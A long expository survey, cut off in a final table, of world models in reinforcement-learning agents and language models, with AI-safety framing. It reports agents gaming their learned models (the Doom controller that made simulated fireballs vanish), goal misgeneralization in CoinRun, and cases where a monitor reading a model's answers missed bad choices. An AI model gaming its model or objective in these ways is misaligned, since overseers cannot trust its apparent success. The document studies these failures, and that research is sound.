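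A table cannot hold every possible screen of a video game, so later systems use neural networks. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which turns each observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the situation. Its model predicts the next hidden state and the reward from the current hidden state and a possible action. It also estimates how good each hidden state is and which actions look promising there. Before every move, a search uses these predictions to compare sequences of actions. Training adjusts the networks to bring the predicted rewards, values and actions closer to the results of real play and of the search. The hidden states don't have to resemble the board, so the agent can in effect learn whatever internal rules make its planning accurate.

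The Dreamer systems mostly use their models for practice rather than for search. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the agent first trains a world model on real experience. It then generates imagined sequences of compact states and uses them to improve an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates later rewards. The critic's target for each imagined step is

target now = predicted reward + γ × [(1 − λ) × critic's value of the next state + λ × target at the next step].

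If λ is 0, the target uses the critic's estimate after one imagined step. If λ is 1, it sums the imagined rewards to the end of the sequence and uses the critic only for what comes after.

Model errors therefore affect the two kinds of agent differently. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a planner uses predictions to select its next action, whereas learning in imagination carries prediction errors into the policy and the value estimates. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that a policy may keep the biases of its imagined experience even if it never uses the model again. If developers correct the world model after training, a planner can use the better predictions for its next action, but developers have to retrain a policy that learned in imagination.

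### What the models have to represent

The agent DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct the images it receives and to predict rewards. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) blocked the learning signal from one task or the other to test which of them shapes the agent's internal states. The agent's performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstruction.

Training a model to reconstruct images makes it less likely to omit an entity merely because the reward ignores it. An animal on a pile of cloth changes the image whether or not anyone has assigned it a value. But an animal that covers 100 pixels of a 640 × 360 image takes up only 0.04% of it, so a model can reconstruct images well and still leave the animal out. Reconstruction also wastes capacity on elaborate backgrounds. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents Dreamer-CDP, a variant that doesn't reconstruct pixels for this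 reason. Other models represent space directly. Wang and colleagues cite OccWorld, which predicts which parts of the three-dimensional space around a car will be occupied.

| System | What its model has to predict | How a bystander could go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q | The next state and reward, in states that a designer defines | The designer's states do not mention it |
| MuZero | Rewards, values and good actions | It never affects the score |
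| DreamerV3 | Images, rewards and whether the episode continues | It takes up too little of the image |
| OccWorld | Occupied space | It is rare, or hidden from the sensors |

### Dreamer 4

Minecraft has become a standard test for these agents because finding a diamond requires a long series of steps in a world that is different every time. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to find one from scratch without human data. It needed about nine days of continuous play, according to Scientific American.

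*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned Minecraft without playing it. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human games. Its world model first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict the rewards for twenty tasks. Finally, it practised inside the world model, which was no longer updated. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. Practice inside the model helped most with the harder items.

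Some details of the training guard against overly optimistic predictions. Half of the clips showed players completing a task, and Hafner and colleagues excluded those clips from the world model's prediction training because a model trained mostly on successes will predict success too often. They also hid the agent's current task from the part of the network that predicts the future, so that predictions could depend on the agent's actions but not on its goal. During imagined practice, a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour kept the agent close to situations that the recordings covered.

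Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside Dreamer 4's model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. That earlier model tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model is consistent only over 9.6 seconds. A monster out of view for longer than that may no longer exist in the imagined world. It would then be a missing entity, even though the model can represent monsters.

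Another experiment tested how well the model predicted the effects of actions in the Nether, a region of the game full of lava and unfamiliar blocks. One version had watched videos of the Nether and one other unusual region, but had seen players' actions only in the ordinary world. It scored 76% to 80% on a scale where 0% is the performance of a model trained with no action data and 100% is that of a model trained with all of it. A version that had never watched the Nether did poorly, which suggests that knowledge of how actions work carried over to new surroundings only if the training videos included them.

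Later work has extended the approach. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) combined real and imagined practice, as Dyna did. Its agent reached 69.7% of the maximum reward in the survival game Craftax-classic, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for people. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a model that generates interactive worlds in real time, with sound and more advanced physics.

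### An agent that cheated in its own dream

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains the classic demonstration of what can go wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber used a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A very simple controller with 1,088 adjustable parameters then learned to dodge the fireballs by training only inside the second network's predictions, which Ha and Schmidhuber call a dream. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counted as solving the task.

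In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the predictor's simulation from ever shooting. In some runs, when a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. It could do this partly because it received the predictor's internal state as an input, like a player who could read the game engine's memory. The skill was useless in the real game, where moving this way does not stop the fireballs.

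The predictor produces probabilities, so Ha and Schmidhuber could make the dream more or less random by changing a setting called the temperature. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The table gives average scores and standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
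| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost the whole minute in its dream but only about five and a half seconds in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber say it did worse than random play. Scores varied so much that the 17-step gap could easily be chance, but either way the controller had learned nothing useful.

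The low temperature had in effect removed the fireballs. Suppose the predictor chooses between two distinct futures and gives a new fireball a 10% chance. A temperature of 0.1 reduces that chance to about one in 3.5 billion, while 0.5 reduces it to 1.2% and 1.15 raises it to 13%. The trained network still gave fireballs some probability, but the controller practised in a world where the most likely outcome almost always happened. It therefore practised with too little doubt about what would happen next, much like an agent that acts on its single best guess.

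Extra randomness also spoils tricks that depend on the predictor responding identically each time, but it does not make the predictor more accurate. The model never got the number of monsters right, and *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, mentions that agents in the more random dreams sometimes died for no apparent reason.

A temperature of 0.10 gave the highest score in the dream, and only the real games showed that 1.15 was better. Someone training this agent for a task too dangerous to test would have had only the dream scores to go by, and would have picked the useless controller.

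### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the Doom case, attributes the failure to an agent optimising against the quirks of a neural network. This is model exploitation, and it can happen without the agent looking for mistakes on purpose. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all really worth 0, and its model misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The errors average out across the plans, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 25, all of it error. With 10,000 plans, the highest estimate will be about 39.

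If the plans' true values also have a standard deviation of 10, the plan that looks best out of 100 appears to be worth about 35 but is really worth about 18. Planning with a flawed model can therefore be much better than not planning, even though the agent expects twice what it gets. But the model's worst errors tend to occur where training data are scarce, and a plan that leads there can look very good simply because nothing in the data contradicts it.

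*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in the real environment. The recycling robot's model without animals is exploitable because it rates compacting at 10 and checking first at 9, when their true values are −10.2 and 8.8. The paper proves that if an agent can choose among all possible policies, including ones that change over time, such a reversal always exists unless the model ranks all policies in their true order or rates them all the same.

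Limiting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. Under mild conditions, there is always an imperfect but useful reward function that reverses none of the rankings on such a list, but the paper gives a counterexample showing that the same isn't true of world models. Still, a reversal between two almost equally good policies does little damage, and the theorem does not show that training will find a harmful one. The paper therefore defines a weaker form of exploitation that tolerates small errors, and derives a planning horizon within which a model is safe from anything worse.

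### How small errors compound

How far ahead an agent imagines matters because each prediction is the starting point for the next. If every step has a 1% chance of an error that later steps cannot repair, 37% of imagined futures have no such error after 100 steps, but fewer than 1% have none after 500.

In other cases the error is a distance, and its growth depends on the system. If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds 0.01, the total after 50 steps is about 0.1 when L is 0.9, 0.5 when L is 1, and 11.6 when L is 1.1. L is below 1 for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl and above 1 for a pencil balanced on its point.

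Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, calculate how much such errors can distort the value of a policy. They treat the prediction of states and the prediction of rewards as separate sources of error:

error in value ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))].

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in predicted rewards and states. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how strongly the next state, the reward and the policy's action respond to a small change in their inputs. If γ is 0.9, L_r is 1, L_π is 0.1 and L_f is 0.9, an error in rewards is multiplied by up to 10 and an error in states by up to about 91. If L_f rises to 1, the multiplier for state errors rises to 990.

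The bound held in all 525 simulated cases that Timor and colleagues tried. It was typically about 65 times larger than the actual error, though in a few cases the two were almost equal. It does not cover systems in which γL_f(1 + L_π) reaches 1. A more serious problem for safety is that ε_dyn is the largest error over all states and actions, including those no one has tested. A model with tiny errors on its test data can still have an enormous ε_dyn if it badly mispredicts what happens to piles with a cat inside.

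Timor and colleagues also distinguish random errors in the reward from consistent ones. With enough imagined practice, random errors average out and leave the direction of learning unchanged, but a consistent bias remains however much the agent practises. For example, a reward model that has never learned to penalise crushing animals has a consistent bias.

One remedy is to plan only a short way ahead and replan after each real step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) took this approach and found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when its agent swung a jointed pendulum upright over thirty test runs. The paper suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning explain the result, but cautions that models of other tasks may be less accurate. An agent that plans only a short way ahead also misses later harm unless its estimate of long-run value accounts for it, and replanning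 cannot undo something irreversible.

As a policy improves, it starts to visit new states, where a world model whose weights haven't changed can be less reliable. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a method for training robot policies that addresses this problem by feeding the updated policy's behaviour back into the world model. DayDreamer also kept updating its model as physical robots collected new experience. Such feedback can correct an overoptimistic model, but the robot may first have to act on the model's wrong prediction.

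### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

An agent that could tell where its model was unreliable could avoid relying on the model there. The usual approach is to train an ensemble, several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and often differ where data are scarce.

PETS, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, follows each candidate plan through several such networks and averages the results. On a simulated running robot, it matched two model-free methods with 8 and 125 times less experience. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, address agents that learn from fixed recordings and so cannot test their models by acting. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

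penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated uncertainty.

If a new manoeuvre has a predicted reward of 10 with an uncertainty of 3, and λ is 2, the agent rates it at 4 and prefers a familiar one worth 8. MOReL instead ends the imagined episode with a large loss when the networks' predictions differ by more than a set threshold. Both methods approximate the pessimism described in the previous section without considering every possible world.

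Uncertainty penalties raised scores on standard benchmarks of simulated robots, but not necessarily for the reason their designers intended. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned models in methods that use these penalties with the true dynamics. The agents should have improved, but they failed completely. These methods keep imagined sequences short to limit compounding errors, so some states appear only at the very end of a sequence. The agent never learns what follows these states and may rate them far too highly. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mainly been correcting this overestimation rather than errors in the model.

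More recent work leaves it unclear how much protection ensembles give. *Dream-MPC* recommends them as a further precaution, but its small prediction gap is not evidence that they work. According to *Physical AI*, evaluating imagined learning still requires real interactions or recordings the model has not seen, and learned rewards need a separate check.

A more basic limitation of ensembles is that they can miss an entity absent from their training data when the input looks familiar. Suppose five networks learn from the same fifty piles of cloth, none of which contained an animal. If an animal is then hidden in an ordinary-looking pile, all five will still predict a clean bale, so their disagreement will be close to zero and the robot will receive no penalty. Disagreement shows only where the data allowed these particular networks to reach different predictions, and they can all be wrong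 together. If a later pile is warm and moving, the networks may well give scattered predictions, which would give the robot a reason to stop even without the concept of an animal.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent can also predict its surroundings well and still pursue something its designers did not want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model-free agent on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels full of pits and monsters. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still crossed the pits and avoided the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

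The reward function was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward during training, so nothing in the training favoured the intended goal. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a few percent of the training levels, the failure became much less common. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers later made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

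These failures look like missing values, but the CoinRun agent might instead have learned to treat the coin as background, because it didn't need the coin to find its way when the coin was always in the same place.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and lost points. Designers may easily miss such a mistake, because following the partner works very well when the partner is an expert.

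Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examine why ordinary training leaves the ambiguity unresolved. If only one level in a thousand separates the coin from the right-hand wall, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of the average reward. They propose training the agent to minimise its regret in the worst level, so that a rare level can matter as much as a common one. In theory this rules out goal misgeneralisation in their setting. In grid worlds, existing methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust than ordinary training, but they did not always succeed. Designers still have to supply a set of possible levels that includes some where the coin is away from the wall.

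### Editing a plan inside a model-free agent

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it lacks an entity or only a value. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level impossible. The agent has a memory and can do several rounds of computation before each move, but its developers gave it no separate world model or search procedure.

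Bush and colleagues trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes could recover much of the agent's route many moves in advance. When the agent had to wait a few steps before its first move, the plan in its activations became more accurate. The plan seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets at the same time.

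To test whether the agent used this plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one, then altered the agent's activations to represent a plan to take the longer one. The agent usually took the longer route. The board was unchanged, so the altered plan must have caused the change in behaviour.

Unlike the agents that Richens and colleagues tested, which were all model-based, the Sokoban agent developed its own predictions and used them, which is strong evidence that a model-free agent can plan. But the network's memory has the same grid layout as the board, which makes a plan far easier to find than in most networks, and the researchers knew which concepts to look for. The two concepts also combine what the agent expects with what it intends, so a probe might show that the agent never plans to push a certain box, but not whether it sees no value in doing so or believes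 the box cannot move.

### What toy worlds leave out

Changing only the temperature of a dream or the position of a coin shows what caused a failure, and the mechanisms do not depend on the games being simple. Any planner that chooses the best of many uncertain estimates will tend to choose an overestimate. But how often these mechanisms lead to harm depends on the environment, and the failure rate in CoinRun is weak evidence of the rate in a warehouse.

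An agent can also learn the dangers in a game unusually easily. A Doom player can die thousands of times without harm, and fireballs appear in almost every game. Rarer events may be missing from the training data. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings, and an event that happens once every 10,000 hours has a 78% chance of never occurring in that time. The makers of a game also decide which events to record, and Hafner and colleagues could take their rewards from this record. There is no comparable list of every harm a robot might do in a real recycling plant.

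More realistic simulators may narrow the gap, but simulators that are themselves learned models bring a new difficulty. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulation can look convincing without following correct physics, and that a simulated test is informative only if the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system being tested. If an agent's world model and the simulator both learned from the same videos, a hazard missing from the videos will probably be missing from both, and the agent will pass the test despite the hazard.

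## What can be read inside language models, and whether it drives their actions

Researchers study what a language model represents by probing and editing its activations, much as others did with the Sokoban agent. A language model's activations are long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token.

### Training and checking a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents animals hidden in piles of cloth. The researcher gives the model thousands of descriptions of piles, records its activations and labels each recording with the right answer. The researcher then trains a probe, a classifier that predicts the answer from the activations, on most of the recordings and tests it on the rest. A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding the results, then picks the answer with the highest score.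 A nonlinear probe does some further computation of its own on the activations before it scores the answers.

A probe's high test score can be misleading. If 98% of the piles contain no animal, a probe that always answers "no animal" is right 98% of the time. If descriptions of occupied piles tend to include the word "warm", the probe may have learned only to detect that word. A powerful probe may also compute the answer from activations that merely record the input. One check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which still passes on some information about its input. Another is to test how well simple features of the text alone predict the answer.

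Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the second check into a formula:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score that simple features of the input allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows. In the example, if the floor is 98% and the ceiling is 100%, a probe that is right 98.5% of the time has closed only a quarter of the gap between them. When a danger is rare, a probe with high accuracy may therefore be little better than the floor.

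Noisier data can also lower the ceiling on a probe's score. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested them on noisier data. The probe's score for one hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four fifths of the headroom. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the network had stopped representing the quantity. Likewise, if a probe for animals stops working in a dusty plant, the reason may be only that the dust hides the animals.

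Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information is available in a model's activations. A robot's activations may contain the colour of each box it lifts, because the camera image does, even if colour has no effect on its actions. Only editing the activations, as in the Sokoban study, can show that a model uses the information a probe finds.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment to combine probes with such edits uses the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the other colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but finding the colours requires working out every flip.

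Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the previous moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. There are four possible opening moves, and when they left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one, the error rate on those games was still only 0.02%, so the model could not simply have memorised them.

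At the best layer, a nonlinear probe misread 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 25% in an untrained network, so this kind of probe could not recover the board from just any record of the moves. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as the opposite colour. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

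Linear probes did badly, misreading at least 20% of the squares. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the doubt this left, that the nonlinear probe might be partly computing the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed that doubt by using probes that classified each square as belonging to the current player, the opponent or nobody, instead of as black, white or empty. A linear probe could then read up to 99.6% of the squares correctly. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

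Garg's re-test supports the correction. A simple predictor that knows who placed each disc but ignores all flips gets 80% of the colours right. The linear probe for black and white gets only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. When discs are labelled as the current player's or the opponent's, the simple predictor gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%.

The first linear probes missed information that the network contained because their categories matched people's descriptions better than the network's. Similarly, if an investigator probes an agent for "bystander" and finds nothing, the agent may still represent bystanders under another description, such as "moving obstacle".

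Later work has repeated the main result in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned the board layout, with similar internal features. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites a chess study in which editing the model's internal representation of the pieces also shifted its predicted moves as expected.

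In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello-GPT result as support for the view that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it for prediction, but concludes that calling this a world model adds nothing to the case for understanding. The experiments also concern only the current board position. Othello-GPT has no goal, so there is no goal-directed choice between legal moves to explain.

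### One model of the board or many local rules

A network can represent the board accurately without using one general procedure to compute it. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, Othello-GPT often computed all the legal moves before the layer where it completed its representation of the board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage, which suggests that it was using several methods at once.

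Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for rules that individual neurons follow. They fitted each neuron with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The paper also describes a neuron from earlier work that follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is wrong whenever D4 is empty, so other neurons have to correct it.

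To test whether the model relies on such neurons, Singh and colleagues switched off those that respond to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell almost to zero in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific, but the model could still predict the move in most positions. The researchers conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. More than half of the neurons in the layer don't fit short rules.

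Researchers call an explanation of this kind a bag of heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies the idea to language models that compare measurements. Each heuristic is a cue that helps to predict the model's answer without being the full rule. When a model compares 900 grams with 2 kilograms, for example, the numbers favor the first and the units favor the second. A weighted mixture of the two cues would usually put the quantities in the right order. The paper cautions that such an account can fit a model's answers without being the only possible description of its computation.

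This doesn't refute the original result, because many local rules can together produce a correct board. However, a network that has learned each line of squares separately may fail on a line it has rarely seen, while someone who understands how discs flip can apply the rule anywhere. An agent that had learned about hazards in the same piecemeal way might avoid crushing an animal on a conveyor belt but still crush one in a sack.

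Researchers found that a language model trained further on stories about a small, simple world kept track of that world's state, but they had no evidence that the same representation worked for other text. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* calls this kind of representation a local world model, and speculates that general-purpose systems may contain nothing broader.

### Places, truth and users

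Othello-GPT was trained only on game moves, but in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar structure in Llama-2, a family of models trained on ordinary text. They reported that linear probes could recover the coordinates of places mentioned in a model's input. According to *Emergent World Beliefs*, they also found that historical names lined up along a direction corresponding to time.

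A place's name can itself indicate the region, as endings such as "-ville" and "-grad" do. Garg found that counts of short letter sequences in place names predicted world coordinates with an R² of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect, and American coordinates with an R² of 0.46. The published probes still closed between 63% and 77% of the gap between these scores and 1, so the main claim holds. Within New York City, the names alone reached 0.33, while the published scores were 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one. These scores don't show that either model has a map of the city, since many of the names contain a borough or a street number. Even the world-scale scores don't show whether a model uses the coordinates when it answers a question or plans a route.

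Garg also re-examined probes for whether a statement is true. In some sets of statements about numbers, the wording alone predicted whether a statement was true at least 97% of the time. But probes trained on these sets were also 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where the wording did not help. This is good evidence that the activations distinguish true statements from false ones in a fairly general way.

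The result for users was less clear. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but a classifier given only the text of the conversation did about as well. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot represented the user or just the words, which an investigator might need to know after an accident.

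### The belief-action gap

An agent may represent a fact correctly, want the right outcome and still make a move that fits neither. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure this in gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized language model. The model controlled an agent that had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid with 39 open squares. Before each move, the model received the whole grid as text and was told whether the agent had the key. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose to move one square left, right, up or down. The study covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs on a single map.

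Okcu and colleagues compared two moments in each decision, one when they made the model choose without reasoning and one when it chose after reasoning. At both moments, probes read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Combining these readings gives a belief, a probability for each of the 142 possible states.

The study infers the agent's values from its choices. It assumes that the agent compares the states its four possible moves would lead to, and usually picks the one it values most:

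P(move) ∝ exp(value of the state that the move leads to).

Each state's value is a weighted sum of the model's activations for that state, with weights chosen to make the observed moves as likely as possible.

The agent's regret is how much worse its move was than the best move in each possible state, averaged over its belief. It has two parts:

belief-action gap = average value of the best single move − average value of the move it made

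value of information = average value if it could learn the state and then choose − average value of the best single move

Okcu and colleagues give a made-up example in which an agent moves right, for an average value of 2.47. Moving up would have averaged 3.95, so the belief-action gap is 1.48. If the agent could have learned its exact position first, it would have averaged 5.34, so that information was worth another 1.39, which brings the total regret to 2.87.

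The next table shows results averaged over all decisions, and over the 762 decisions in states absent from the probes' training data.

| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

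After reasoning, the agent's moves matched its estimated beliefs and values more closely, although those beliefs had become less precise. In new states, the probes' accuracy on the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. The probes' top prediction for the agent's position was within one square of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after.

The rise in the value of information from 0.214 to 0.314 may show only that the agent's position was harder to read where the probes looked, not that reasoning made the agent forget where it was. The probes read the last three tokens before the move, where the model may not have needed its exact position. The grid stayed in the model's context throughout, and a language model can use earlier text at any point.

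The fall in the belief-action gap is also less certain than it looks. In new states, the inferred values predicted 29.2% of the moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Random guessing among four moves would get 25%, and always guessing the most common move would do better. If the inferred values are mostly wrong, sensible moves will look inconsistent with them, so some of the improvement may come from a better estimate of the agent's values. The two sets of values may also be on different scales, although the gap also falls as a share of total regret, from 69% to 46%.

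More direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model about the same grid, it correctly answered in all three cases that the way was blocked. The agent had the concept of a wall and could tell that one was there. It also had no apparent reason to make the move, which left it where it was. This looks like a fourth kind of failure, besides a missing entity, a missing value and a missing doubt, in which the agent has what it needs to choose well but its choice doesn't follow from it.

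Three cases can't show how common this is, and the researchers chose these three because they were failures. They also asked their questions in a separate run, and a direct question about a wall may lead the model to check something it had overlooked when choosing a move.

### When the agent settles on a move

The model's written reasoning is a poor guide to when it makes its choice. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made the model choose a move immediately. The move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 by the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average and typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model clearly stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled before the statement,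 usually about 520 tokens earlier.

Changes in the model's preferred move rarely coincided with a change in what it reported about the grid. The researchers asked six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door at each stage of 46 decisions. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct, so someone monitoring only the answers would have seen nothing wrong. Still, adding the answers to other signals made it easier to predict when a good move was about to be replaced by a worse one.

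### Editing the text and editing the activations

To find out what controls the choice, Okcu and colleagues first changed the text. They paired the grid from one decision with part of the model's reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different move. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the grid. Telling the model to disregard the inserted reasoning made little difference.

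A short addition to the model's reasoning was often enough to change its move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a claim that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time when the probability of the move it would otherwise have chosen was still below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

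Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at the last twelve tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could estimate fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

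The comparison is somewhat unfair because a new sentence affects every layer of the network, whereas the activation edits changed a few tokens at one layer. In Othello-GPT, edits worked well only when they covered several layers. The added sentence also specified which move to make, so its success shows that the model follows its own text but gives little evidence of whether the model acts on its beliefs about the grid.

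The activation edits left that question open as well. They targeted the model's choice of move, whereas the Othello researchers changed how the model represented the board. The equivalent test would make the model represent an open square as a wall, without changing the text, and check whether the agent goes around that square.

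## Tests of how language models behave: coherent maps, coherent values, known limits

In a behavioural test, researchers give a model a task and try to infer from its behaviour what it represents, what it values and what it is uncertain about. They don't need access to the model's activations.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained small language models on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a line of text with an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The models never saw the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

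All three models did very well on the usual tests. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and 96% to 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

However, legal moves are weak evidence of a good map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

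They therefore designed two harder tests, which look at whole series of turns. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test checks whether the model, given two different situations, finds the continuations that are legal in only one of them. They also added detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The next table gives the test scores, where 1 is perfect, and the share of valid routes at different detour rates.

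| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
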